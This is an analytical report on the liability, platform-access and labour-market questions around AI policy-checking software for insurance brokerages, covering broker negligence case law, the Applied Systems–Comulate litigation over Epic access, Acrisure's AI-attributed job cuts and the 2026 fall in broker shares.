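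Some gaps appear only when the checker reads two policies together. Suppose an umbrella policy starts paying once a vehicle claim exceeds $1 million, but the client's vehicle policy pays only $500,000. The client must pay the $500,000 in between. Each policy may match its own quote, so software that checks them separately will miss the gap. Policies can also become wrong during the year as contractors and trucking firms change equipment.

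Missing policies are even harder to catch. Big I's advice comes from someone who has personally had three commercial policies fail to renew. In one case a fairly new agent had no system for tracking renewals, and in another the system failed. Software that starts work when a policy arrives needs a separate list of expected policies to detect a missing one.

Neither Big I nor Utica National gives the share of claims due to each cause, so their lists can't show how many claims better policy checking would prevent.

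### What a client has to prove

In a typical negligence suit, the client must prove that the brokerage owed it a duty, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a financial loss. Causation can be hard to prove. If no carrier would have sold a contractor insurance without a residential exclusion, the contractor would have lacked that coverage even if the brokerage had spotted the exclusion. The contractor might still argue that it would have turned down the job if it had known about the exclusion.

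New York's highest court considered a broker's failure to obtain coverage in *American Building Supply v. Petrocelli Group* (2012). The client said it had asked its broker for liability insurance covering injuries to employees. The policy excluded those injuries, and the carrier refused to pay after an employee was hurt. The broker argued that the client had received the policy and never complained. The court let the suit go ahead, holding that a client's failure to read its policy might reduce the damages but did not bar the claim.

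A check against the client's request would have exposed that exclusion before the accident.

States differ on how much responsibility the client bears. In *Aden v. Fortsh* (2001), New Jersey's Supreme Court did not let a broker reduce damages by blaming the client for not reading the policy. The same missed exclusion could cost a brokerage more in New Jersey than in New York.

States also differ on the duty to give advice. In *Murphy v. Kuhn* (1997), New York's highest court held that agents ordinarily have no continuing duty to recommend more coverage, although a special relationship with the client can create one. A brokerage that promises to measure every client's coverage against industry benchmarks might widen its duty to advise.

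### Who pays when the software misses an error

The client's agreement is with the brokerage, so the brokerage is the obvious target of a lawsuit. If the court awards $400,000 and the brokerage's liability policy covers the claim with a $25,000 deductible, the brokerage pays the first $25,000 and its insurer pays the rest. The brokerage also loses staff time and may suffer damage to its reputation, according to Big I.

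Either the brokerage or its insurer could then try to recover money from Fulcrum. That would be difficult because Fulcrum's published terms make the customer responsible for checking the output. A large brokerage could negotiate a contract in which Fulcrum agrees to pay for certain losses, but Fulcrum could pay only what its own insurance and cash cover. It is a young company, and one missed endorsement can lead to a seven-figure claim.

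A brokerage also needs to know whether its liability policy covers work done with AI. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for errors-and-omissions and other policies that removes coverage for claims arising from almost any use of AI. If a brokerage's policy contained such wording, its insurer might refuse to pay for an error that Fulcrum's software had missed. The brokerage could argue that the carrier made the error and an account manager approved the check, but it would have to win that argument while defending itself against the client. It would be safer to ask the insurer about the software before using it.

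State guidance on AI in insurance has focused mainly on carriers. In a 2023 model bulletin, the NAIC told carriers to maintain written controls over their AI systems and examine outside suppliers. The bulletin is not addressed to brokerages that use AI to compare documents. New York's cybersecurity regulation applies to licensed brokers, with exemptions for small firms. In October 2024, the state's regulator explained how the regulation applies to risks from AI. Brokers subject to the full regulation must consider the security of vendors that hold their data. The regulation does not set a standard for how accurately software must read a policy.

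### Whether a record of every check helps the brokerage

Utica National says that good, uniform procedures and thorough documentation can defeat many claims. Big I warns that mistakes get through when employees follow different procedures. Software that runs the same check on every policy and keeps the results should help with both consistency and documentation. If a client sues over a missing endorsement, the brokerage could show when it found the omission, asked the carrier to correct it and told the client.

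The same record could also hurt the brokerage. If the software flagged the missing endorsement and an account manager dismissed the flag, the client's lawyer would not have to argue that a careful broker should have noticed the problem, because the record would show that the brokerage had been alerted. False alarms make this more likely, because someone dismissing dozens of them could easily dismiss a real flag too.

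An error that the software never flagged leaves a less damaging record, because the brokerage can show that it had a procedure and followed it. The client might reply that relying on the procedure was careless, especially if staff knew the software had trouble with reworded exclusions.

A brokerage also takes a risk if it promises checks and then fails to do them. Utica National notes that an agency that routinely warns clients about cancellations can face a claim when it fails to send a warning. A client who has heard that the brokerage checks every policy could make a similar argument about one that nobody checked.

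On balance, the record probably helps a brokerage that deals with its flags. Skipping checks would not remove the evidence, because the faulty policy would still be in the file. A flag raised before a loss also gives the brokerage time to fix the coverage, which may prevent a claim. A brokerage can reduce the risk from dismissed flags by having staff write down a short reason for dismissing each important one.

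Some of the most useful evidence has to come from the client, and a policy check does not produce it. Big I recommends sending a form that records the client's decision to decline coverage, and says proof of sending it can help even if the client never returns it.

### How outside software connects to Applied Epic

Fulcrum's software reads from and writes to Applied Epic, so it needs Applied Systems to keep cooperating, or at least to tolerate it. Another vendor, Comulate, sells AI software that connects to Epic and automates brokerages' accounting. Its legal dispute with Applied shows how much control Applied has.

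Customers can connect other programs to Epic through a software development kit (SDK). Applied gives each authorised customer a key that gives access only to that customer's data, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026). The contract in the case allowed only named users to use Epic, and only for the customer's own insurance operations. It authorised a connection to one outside program, HubSpot, and prohibited using the SDK to develop software for sale to others or build a competing product.

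### The lawsuits of November 2025 and January 2026

Applied sued Comulate on 21 November 2025. It alleged that Comulate had set up a fake insurance agency to steal trade secrets and had spent more than 19 months reverse-engineering Applied's software (Insurance Journal, *Applied Systems, Comulate Spar Over Trade Secret Theft Allegations*, 2025). Comulate replied that Applied had known about its access and not objected. On 3 December, Comulate filed its own case in Delaware, accusing Applied of trying to destroy a company it had failed to buy.

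Comulate asked the Delaware Court of Chancery for a temporary restraining order to preserve its access while the case proceeded. The court's *Order Resolving Plaintiff’s Motion to Expedite and Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) "largely denied" the request but held Applied to a promise to maintain access for existing joint customers until 30 June 2026 or a ruling on Applied's motion to dismiss, whichever came first. Applied presented the order as a defeat for Comulate, leaving out the promise, while Comulate's *Applied Systems Antitrust Litigation* describes it as emergency protection for customers, leaving out the denial.

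Comulate dropped the Delaware case and filed an antitrust suit in federal court in Illinois on 19 January 2026. Comulate's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Applied controls more than 80 per cent of the market for agency management systems at large brokerages and is using that position to take over the market for accounting software. Comulate's lawyer later put Applied's share at 92 per cent of a market of very large brokerages. Both figures are allegations, and they probably differ because they rest on different definitions of the market. Applied's own figure for the largest brokers doesn't settle the matter because it covers all of the company's products.

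Comulate also alleges a pattern of conduct by Applied. It says Applied paid about $80 million for TechCanary, a rival management system, and shut it down. When the payments company ePayPolicy refused to be bought, Applied allegedly had it banned from the industry's main conference for Epic users. Comulate says Applied also raised integration fees by as much as 675 per cent and demanded the right to claim Comulate's intellectual property if Applied decided the two companies were competitors.

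Applied calls the antitrust claims a distraction from Comulate's fraud. According to MLex's *Applied Systems says Comulate aims to use US antitrust law to entrench* (2026), Applied said in its motion to dismiss that it had proposed at least four commercial arrangements between early 2023 and mid-2025 and that Comulate had rejected them all.

### The injunction of 11 February

Judge Manish Shah, who is hearing both federal cases, granted Applied a preliminary injunction on 11 February. This is a temporary order based on which side seems likely to win, so it does not decide the case. Applied had asked for it solely on its breach-of-contract claim, so Shah did not have to decide whether Comulate had stolen trade secrets.

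Comulate admitted that PBC Consulting, which had signed up for Epic in March 2024 as an insurance agency, was not a real company. Applied became suspicious in October 2025 because PBC was using Epic's accounting functions ten times as heavily as firms 500 times its size. An investigator traced the account to an engineer's LinkedIn profile with a stock photograph and found that its traffic came from Comulate's offices and cloud systems.

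Comulate's chief executive, Jordan Katz, said the company had used PBC as a "sandbox", a test account kept separate from real customers' data. He said Applied had agreed in May 2023 to provide a test environment but never delivered it. Comulate also said it had shown the account in a product demonstration that four senior Applied employees watched. Shah was not persuaded by the argument that Comulate could have obtained the same information legitimately, since the company had chosen not to do so.

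He found that Comulate had probably broken the contract by using Epic to develop and demonstrate its own product and by sharing access beyond the two named users. At least 12 Comulate employees' email addresses appeared in the account's documents. But Applied had not shown that Comulate had reverse-engineered its software. Comulate's analyst gave a more convincing explanation of the heavy traffic, attributing it to the program repeatedly synchronising data. Applied also had not shown that Comulate's product was derived from Epic, since being able to work with Epic did not make it a copy.

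The *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois gave Comulate seven days to stop using information obtained through PBC. Comulate also had to stop selling products developed with that information, except to customers it already shared with Applied. Applied had to post $1 million as security in case the injunction proved wrongful.

### Comulate's attempts to keep its access

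The exception for existing customers did not remove Applied's 30 June deadline, and on 5 March Shah declined to order Applied to keep the connection open beyond that date. In describing the hearing, Applied Systems told customers that the court had found insufficient merit in Comulate's antitrust claims, while Comulate's *Latest Update* says the court made no ruling on them. The later record supports Comulate's version, because Applied's motion to dismiss those claims was still awaiting a decision in May.

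Comulate also writes in *Court Declines to Intervene as Applied Forecloses Competition* (2026) that Shah initially thought the company was likely to succeed on another claim, tortious interference (wrongfully disrupting someone else's contracts). By Comulate's account, he was open to an injunction but wanted more evidence that customers would leave because of Applied's conduct and not by their own choice.

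Comulate returned in April with statements from more than 20 customers, but Shah refused again on 21 April. Comulate quotes him as saying that Applied had no duty to support it and that Applied's conduct amounted to "harsh but authorized business practices".

On 14 May, Shah rejected a request to reconsider. In the *Transcript of Proceedings* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, he says that Applied could withdraw its support under contract provisions that allow termination at will. He also cites a form that lets Applied revoke a competitor's access. Comulate says it never signed that form and that Applied's contracts with customers do not allow Applied to remove a single vendor. At the hearing, Applied's lawyer replied that only some of those contracts listed Comulate as an authorised integration.

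Judge Shah accepted that Applied "likely did want to eliminate Comulate's competitive threat". But Applied also had a legitimate reason to cut Comulate off, because Comulate had lied about its identity, and the judge thought that reason was probably genuine. Comulate disputes this, saying Applied's president approved a "shutoff directive" in October 2025, the day after a major customer chose Comulate, without mentioning the fake agency.

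By then the approaching deadline had hurt Comulate. Its lawyer told the court that 20 more customers had taken steps to leave, that it had laid off 20 per cent of its workforce and that fewer than 60 customers remained on the Epic connection. Shah blamed the damage on Comulate's own misconduct and refused to protect its access during an appeal.

Applied said in April that it was going ahead with the 30 June cut-off. It is unclear how many customers lost the connection that day. On 1 September, Applied announced that the court had denied most of Comulate's motion to dismiss Applied's suit, allowing the trade-secret and fraud claims to continue. The ruling means the allegations are legally sufficient, but Applied still has to prove them. As of early December 2026, no decision on Applied's motion to dismiss the antitrust suit appears to be public.

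### What the dispute means for Fulcrum

The injunction binds Comulate, and Shah's reasoning relied heavily on the fake agency. A vendor that connected openly, with its customers' permission and Applied's knowledge, would be in a much better position. Applied's lawyer told the court it would be wrong to punish other companies that connect to Epic, because they had not behaved as Comulate had.

Shah's reading of the termination provisions and the competitor form did not depend on the deception. If Fulcrum or its customers have agreed to similar terms, Applied may therefore be able to end Fulcrum's connection even if Fulcrum has done nothing wrong. Fulcrum would have a stronger argument than Comulate that Applied was wrongfully interfering with its contracts, but it might lose customers while making it.

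The antitrust question is also open. In a comparable case, Celonis, whose software analyses how companies carry out their work, alleged that the business software maker SAP bought one of Celonis's competitors and then restricted Celonis's access to data belonging to SAP's customers. In October 2025 a federal court in California allowed most of Celonis's antitrust claims to proceed to discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, according to Fenwick's *Cracks in the Data Door*. The decision doesn't bind the court in Illinois, but it shows that a platform owner can face legal risk for restricting access to customers' data.

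A court victory might come too late for a young company. Comulate's customers supported it in court, yet many prepared to leave because replacing Epic would have been much harder than replacing Comulate. One customer said changing management systems takes years. Fulcrum's customers would face the same choice, and even satisfied ones would probably keep Epic.

A brokerage considering Fulcrum should therefore ask how the software connects and which contract permits it. If Fulcrum uses the SDK, the brokerage should check that its agreement with Applied authorises Fulcrum by name, although Comulate lost access despite being named in some agreements. If the software logs in through a web page as an employee would, the limit to named users may matter. The brokerage should also ask how much notice Applied must give before ending the connection.

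### Applied's own AI products

Applied has a growing commercial reason to favour its own software. It was developing an accounting product called Recon while Comulate was winning customers, and Shah treated the two products as competitors. In November 2026 Applied bought Tailwind, whose AI retrieves documents from carriers (Insurance Journal, *Applied Systems Acquires Insurtech Tailwind*, 2026). According to Applied, some of the largest brokerages in North America already use Tailwind.

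Applied plans to add Tailwind to its AI platform, Epic Conductor. The software will fetch commercial policies that carriers don't send electronically and enter their details in the management system. It will also collect loss runs and put the data into submissions. This overlaps with Fulcrum's document intake, loss-run summaries and record updates. In describing the deal, Applied does not mention comparing an issued policy with the quote, which is the harder part of Fulcrum's work.

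Automatic entry would save typing, but it could overwrite the terms the brokerage ordered, just as an update pushed too early in Fulcrum's software can. Brokerages would still need a separate check, and Applied could decide to build one.

If Fulcrum lost access to Epic, account managers could still upload policies and quotes by hand for the software to compare, as Heffernan's already do for policy checks. Updating the records would be the bigger problem. At 30 seconds each, typing in Higginbotham's 188,391 updates would take about 1,570 hours, or the work of four or five full-time employees over the same 60 days.

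## What happened to brokerage jobs, share prices and business models in 2026

In October 2025 Acrisure, a Michigan brokerage with about 20,000 employees, announced that it would cut 400 accounting jobs, mostly in early 2026. On 20 May 2026 it announced a cut of about 2,250 jobs, or 11 per cent of its workforce, in phases through 2027 and mainly in the United States. Chief executive Greg Williams attributed both cuts to advances in technology and AI. *AI is cutting insurance jobs* (Green, 2026) reports that Williams told employees client work that once took days or weeks now took minutes.

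### Explanations for Acrisure's cuts

No published account of either cut appears to mention Fulcrum. Acrisure cut the accounting jobs because of its own AI platform, which it acquired in 2020 and then developed further, according to Coverager's *Acrisure to lay off 400 employees*. The platform came from Tulco in a deal that Insurance Journal values at about $400 million.

The link to AI is easier to believe for the accounting jobs, because Acrisure named both the work and the software. Reports of the May cut don't say how many account managers will lose their jobs or which programs will do their work. Williams's "days or weeks" may also include a lot of waiting, as Heffernan's old policy checks did, and reducing waiting time doesn't free many employees.

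Kevin Stipe, who runs Reagan, a consulting firm for brokerages, offered a financial explanation for the job cuts in Insurance Journal's *Acrisure to Cut 2,250 Employees, Citing Advances in Technology and AI* (2026). Private equity firms own part of Acrisure and generally buy companies with borrowed money, expecting high growth. Acrisure's organic growth, which excludes acquisitions, was only 1 to 2 per cent in North America in 2025, according to figures Stipe cited. A company with debt has to protect its profit margin sooner than one without.

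Williams had rejected that kind of explanation for the first cut. *Acrisure to Cut 400 Accounting Jobs Next Year Due to AI* (McVicar, 2025) reports him saying that the company was in good financial shape and wanted to remain competitive. But he was talking about 400 jobs, seven months before the larger cut. Both explanations could also be true, since AI can make possible a cut that debt makes urgent. Blaming AI is more flattering than blaming slow growth, particularly for a company that had reportedly considered going public, so Williams's account needs more support than his letter gives it.

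### More clients or fewer employees

Fulcrum and its customers say AI lets account managers serve more clients. Some large brokers also expect to avoid mass layoffs. *AI push won't trigger major layoffs* (Snape, 2026) reports that Powell Brown, chief executive of Brown & Brown, says AI will change roles without causing major job losses. *Marsh looking to cut even more costs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Marsh, the world's largest broker, has begun to "harvest some attrition", which normally means not replacing everyone who leaves. The number of middle- and back-office roles at Marsh is falling, and executives say the savings will pay for new producers.

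Growth largely determines which of these a brokerage chooses. If AI lets each of a brokerage's 100 account managers handle 10 per cent more clients, it needs only 91 of them for its existing clients. If the number of clients grows by 5 per cent a year, the brokerage will need all 100 again in about two years. At 1.5 per cent, that takes more than six years, and a brokerage with debt may cut jobs rather than wait.

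Acrisure's growth was close to the lower rate. Gallagher grew organically by 5 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, while falling insurance prices slowed its rivals (Recamara, 2026, *Gallagher's 5% organic growth looks modest*). Revenue is an imperfect guide to workload, because a broker paid by commission earns less when a client's premium falls, but the policy takes just as long to check. Lower prices can therefore put pressure on staffing even when the workload hasn't fallen.

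### What the employment figures show

American insurance agencies and brokerages had about 1.38 million employees in January 2026, 1.3 per cent fewer than a year earlier, according to official data republished in YCharts' *US Financial Activities, Insurance Agencies, Brokerages, and Related Services Employees* (2026). The Jacobson Group, an insurance recruiter, summarises later figures from the same government statistics. Employment rose 0.1 per cent in the year to March (*May 2026*, 2026), but fell 0.6 per cent in the year to May (*July 2026*, 2026) and 1.1 per cent in the year to July (*September 2026*, 2026).

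January's larger fall doesn't fit a steady decline, probably because the government revises its figures. Still, employment in July was roughly 15,000 jobs lower than a year before. Acrisure's cuts can explain little of that. Even if all 2,250 jobs were American and had gone by July, they would be less than 0.2 per cent of total employment, and Acrisure is spreading the cuts into 2027.

The decline also follows years of growth. FRED's *Employment for Finance and Insurance* (2026), an official annual index that includes self-employed people, rose 0.6 per cent in 2025 and was almost 10 per cent above its 2021 level. Neither series separates account managers at commercial brokerages from people selling car insurance in a small agency, so a large change in the work Fulcrum automates could be hard to see.

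Brokerages have lost a smaller share of their jobs than most other parts of the insurance industry, although reinsurance and title insurance added jobs. Employment fell by 20.9 per cent at claims firms in the year to July, and by 1.7 per cent at property and casualty carriers. In November, insurers cut jobs for the 13th month in a row, according to Sellers (2026), in *Payrolls stall in November as insurers cut jobs*.

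Robert Hartwig, an economist at the University of South Carolina, doubts that AI alone explains the job losses. In *Insurance keeps losing jobs. AI is only part of the story* (Sellers, 2026), he recalls that commentators also expected agents to become obsolete in 1999, when insurers opened online sales portals. He still expects the number of routine jobs to keep falling. Average weekly earnings for agents and brokers rose 6.7 per cent in the year to July, which could mean that brokerages were competing for skilled staff or that lower-paid support staff had left.

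Revenue per employee should rise if AI lets each person do more. At the five large listed brokers in a William Blair report by Klauber and colleagues, it rose from $193,000 in 2016 to $257,000 in 2025. That 33 per cent increase was about the same as the rise in consumer prices, so there was little real gain. Operating profit per employee rose by 74 per cent. Most of this growth came before brokers had AI agents, and the companies will not report full-year results for 2026 until next year.

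### Jobs outside the United States

American employment figures do not count the offshore checkers at outsourcing firms, the workers Fulcrum's software most directly replaces. An outsourcing firm could therefore lose its policy-checking contracts and reassign or dismiss its checkers without changing those figures. No 2026 staffing figures for these firms appear to be public.

Brokers' own low-cost service centers are easier to track. According to Klauber and colleagues, they employ about 13 per cent of Aon's staff, 20 per cent of Marsh's and a quarter of Gallagher's. Their staff do the kind of work that AI agents now do. But brokers are still moving jobs abroad. Baldwin, a smaller listed broker, told investors in June that it would use both automation and offshoring to raise its commercial margin by three to four percentage points.

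Automation inside a brokerage can also take work away from both kinds of center. Aon reports cutting the time for a policy check from 48 hours to 30 minutes, and the time for a certificate from several hours to less than five minutes. Aon does not say how many jobs were affected.

### The fall in broker shares on 9 February

Investors reacted to AI much more abruptly than employers did. On 9 February 2026, Willis Towers Watson's shares fell 12 per cent, their worst day since November 2008. Gallagher fell 9.9 per cent and Aon 9.3 per cent (Hughes, 2026, *Insurance Broker Stocks Sink as AI App Sparks Disruption Fears*). The trigger was an app from Insurify, an online insurance marketplace, that lets people compare car insurance inside ChatGPT. Investors were already nervous because Anthropic had released tools for legal, financial and other office work the week before.

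Car insurance is a small part of what these companies do. A driver can enter a few facts about the car and driving record into an app, which then compares prices for fairly standard coverage. But a contractor may need liability, vehicle and workers' compensation policies from several carriers, each with exclusions to negotiate. After the sale, somebody has to check the policies, issue certificates and argue about denied claims, none of which Insurify's app does.

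Fulcrum's agents do some of this work, but on the broker's behalf. The app threatens a broker's revenue by giving customers another way to buy, whereas policy-checking software reduces the broker's costs. Investors who sold Willis shares because of the app were therefore worried about a different kind of product from Fulcrum's.

Some of them were probably looking further ahead. Cindy Chen, an analyst at CreditSights, told Ross (2026) that the fall reflected fears that AI would eventually displace brokers from their main business. The venture capital firm Sequoia makes that case, arguing that AI is moving from assisting professionals to doing their jobs, and that brokers mostly shop among carriers and fill in forms.

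Chen thought the fear was overdone, because large and mid-sized clients need someone who understands complicated risks. Klauber and colleagues add that a large broker sees hundreds of renewals at once, while a client sees only its own, so the broker knows which carriers are cutting prices and which terms are negotiable. The broker also accepts liability for its professional mistakes.

These replies are convincing for a large company with an unusual risk, but weaker for a small shop whose insurance is nearly as standard as a car policy. The William Blair analysts themselves expect AI to be more useful to new competitors in that market. Chen also limited her judgment to what AI could do in February. Brokers' knowledge of many renewals is a better defense than the difficulty of their work, because a more capable model would still lack information about other clients' negotiations.

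Any spring recovery in the shares was partial or brief. By late June the five large brokers' shares were down 17 per cent on average since the start of the year, the worst performance in at least two decades, according to Klauber and colleagues. *The February 9 Fallacy* (Robinson, 2026), an essay published in April by the University of Wisconsin's business school, had described a steady recovery and called the sell-off an error.

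AI was only part of the reason brokers' shares fell in 2026. The shares had been weakening through 2025 as property insurance prices fell. Forecasts of the brokers' earnings barely changed in 2026, so the shares fell mostly because investors were paying less for the same expected profit.

Marsh's shares had recovered somewhat by autumn. They closed at $177.01 on 13 October, according to Insider Monkey's *Marsh McLennan (MRSH) vs Aon (AON)*, about 9 per cent above the price in William Blair's June report. This is one company's price from eight weeks ago, so it can't show where brokers' shares as a group stand in December. In October the investment bank TD Cowen still expected mid-single-digit organic growth from brokers despite fears about AI, according to Rosanes (2026) in *Brokers favored as P&C pricing splits along property-casualty lines*.

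### Who keeps the savings

William Blair's analysts think the market has overestimated the threat from AI and underestimated the savings. They divide a broker's costs into three layers and estimate how much AI could save in each, after subtracting the cost of the AI.

| Layer | Cost as a share of revenue | Estimated saving on that cost | Gain in operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office (sales and client advice) | 28% | 1% to 5% | 0.3 to 1.4 points |
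| Middle office (including policy checks and certificates) | 30% | 10% to 15% | 3.0 to 4.5 points |
| Back office (accounting, HR and IT) | 13% | 15% to 20% | 1.9 to 2.5 points |
| Total | 71% | | 5.2 to 8.4 points |

On this estimate, the average operating margin would rise from about 30 per cent to 35 to 38 per cent over five to ten years. Elsewhere in the report, the analysts give the back-office saving as 12.5 to 17.5 per cent, but those figures would lower the total by only about 0.3 points.

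The percentages are small compared with claims that a task takes 95 per cent less time, because most of a job consists of other tasks. HUB International, a large private broker, reports an 85 per cent productivity gain in selected uses of AI but a saving of only 2.5 hours per employee per week, or about 6 per cent of a 40-hour week. The analysts' estimates are not fully independent of the companies. Gallagher told investors in June to expect savings of 10 to 15 per cent in client support, the same range the analysts give for the middle office.

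The method also assumes that brokers keep the savings. If competition cut their fees and commissions by 5 per cent, most of the lower estimate would disappear. Klauber and colleagues doubt this will happen, because brokers keep more than 90 per cent of their clients each year. They imagine a finance chief who pays a broker $800,000 and refuses to risk a ten-year relationship for a $50,000 saving. But the finance chief could use the cheaper offer to bargain with the existing broker, so high retention doesn't rule out discounts.

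Carriers also want a share of any savings from AI. In April the insurer Chubb called the cost of intermediaries "excessive" and suggested that AI could reduce it. The analysts reply that commissions have stayed at about the same percentage of premiums for two decades, and that carriers competing for business are in a poor position to offend brokers. Their best evidence is that earlier savings did not bring a matching cut in commissions. Brokers' margins rose from about 23 to 30 per cent between 2016 and 2025, although higher insurance prices and interest rates helped.

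Software vendors will probably get a modest share from the largest brokers, which have other options. HUB uses Anthropic's Claude, and Aon has introduced its own AI assistants. Willis is putting $625 million into an AI plan called Propel, 25 times Fulcrum's total funding, according to *WTW Q2 broking margin rises as firm bets $625 million on AI* (Rosanes, 2026). A regional brokerage can't spend that much, so it has more reason to buy, but it can choose among several vendors, which limits what any of them can charge.

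Brokers will therefore probably keep most of the savings at first. Clients should gain more once many brokers have similar tools, starting with large clients that negotiate a fee. The analysts wrote for investors considering broker shares, and they recommend Aon and Gallagher, so they naturally give more attention to profit than to lower prices for clients.

### Selling software or owning the brokerage

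A company that thinks AI can make brokerages much more profitable could buy one and keep the profit. American Growth Insurance (AGI) has chosen this model. Wheatley reports that it raised almost $70 million in July to buy struggling independent agencies and run them on AI that it refuses to sell to anyone else. Clients would still talk to people, while software did most of the back-office work. AGI expects willing sellers because it estimates that as many as 40 per cent of American agents are within ten years of retirement.

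A company that owns agencies can order every office to use the same procedure, while Fulcrum has to persuade each customer to change. But buying agencies takes far more money. Suppose an agency has $2 million in revenue and $400,000 in profit, and sells for eight times its profit, or $3.2 million. If William Blair's estimates held for such a small firm, it would gain between $104,000 and $168,000 a year. A vendor could charge only part of that amount, but it would not have to spend $3.2 million first. At that price, AGI could buy about 22 agencies with its $70 million. Their combined revenue would be $44 million, less than that of many of Fulcrum's large customers individually.

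AGI must therefore expect to do better than William Blair's estimates, or to add clients without adding staff. It would also take on the agencies' liability for mistakes, which Fulcrum's published terms leave with its customers.

Corridor belongs to a third group of companies, which are building new brokerages around AI. It raised $25 million in September, the same amount as Fulcrum (Bolivar, 2026, *Investors pour capital into AI-native small business health plans*). It has no old systems to replace, but it must win its clients one by one. Corridor arranges health benefits for small businesses, so it doesn't compete directly with the commercial property and casualty brokerages that Fulcrum serves. Harper, which raised $47 million in February, is closer to Fulcrum's market because it sells commercial insurance to small firms.

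Later investors in the last generation of such companies did poorly. Newfront, Next Insurance and Vouch all sold to larger insurance companies for less than their peak valuations, according to Klauber and colleagues. Willis bought Newfront and made Newfront's chief executive its head of AI. The analysts think suppliers such as Fulcrum may have better prospects in the near term, though the new brokerages have generally raised more money at higher valuations.

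Acrisure has already tried something close to AGI's plan. It bought about 1,000 insurance firms, acquired an AI business and used its technology to automate the firms' accounting. Acrisure's revenue grew from $38 million to almost $5 billion in 11 years, but it also took on the debt that Stipe blames for some of the pressure to cut jobs. AGI describes its $70 million as equity, so it does not start with that debt, but buying agencies on Acrisure's scale would take far more money.
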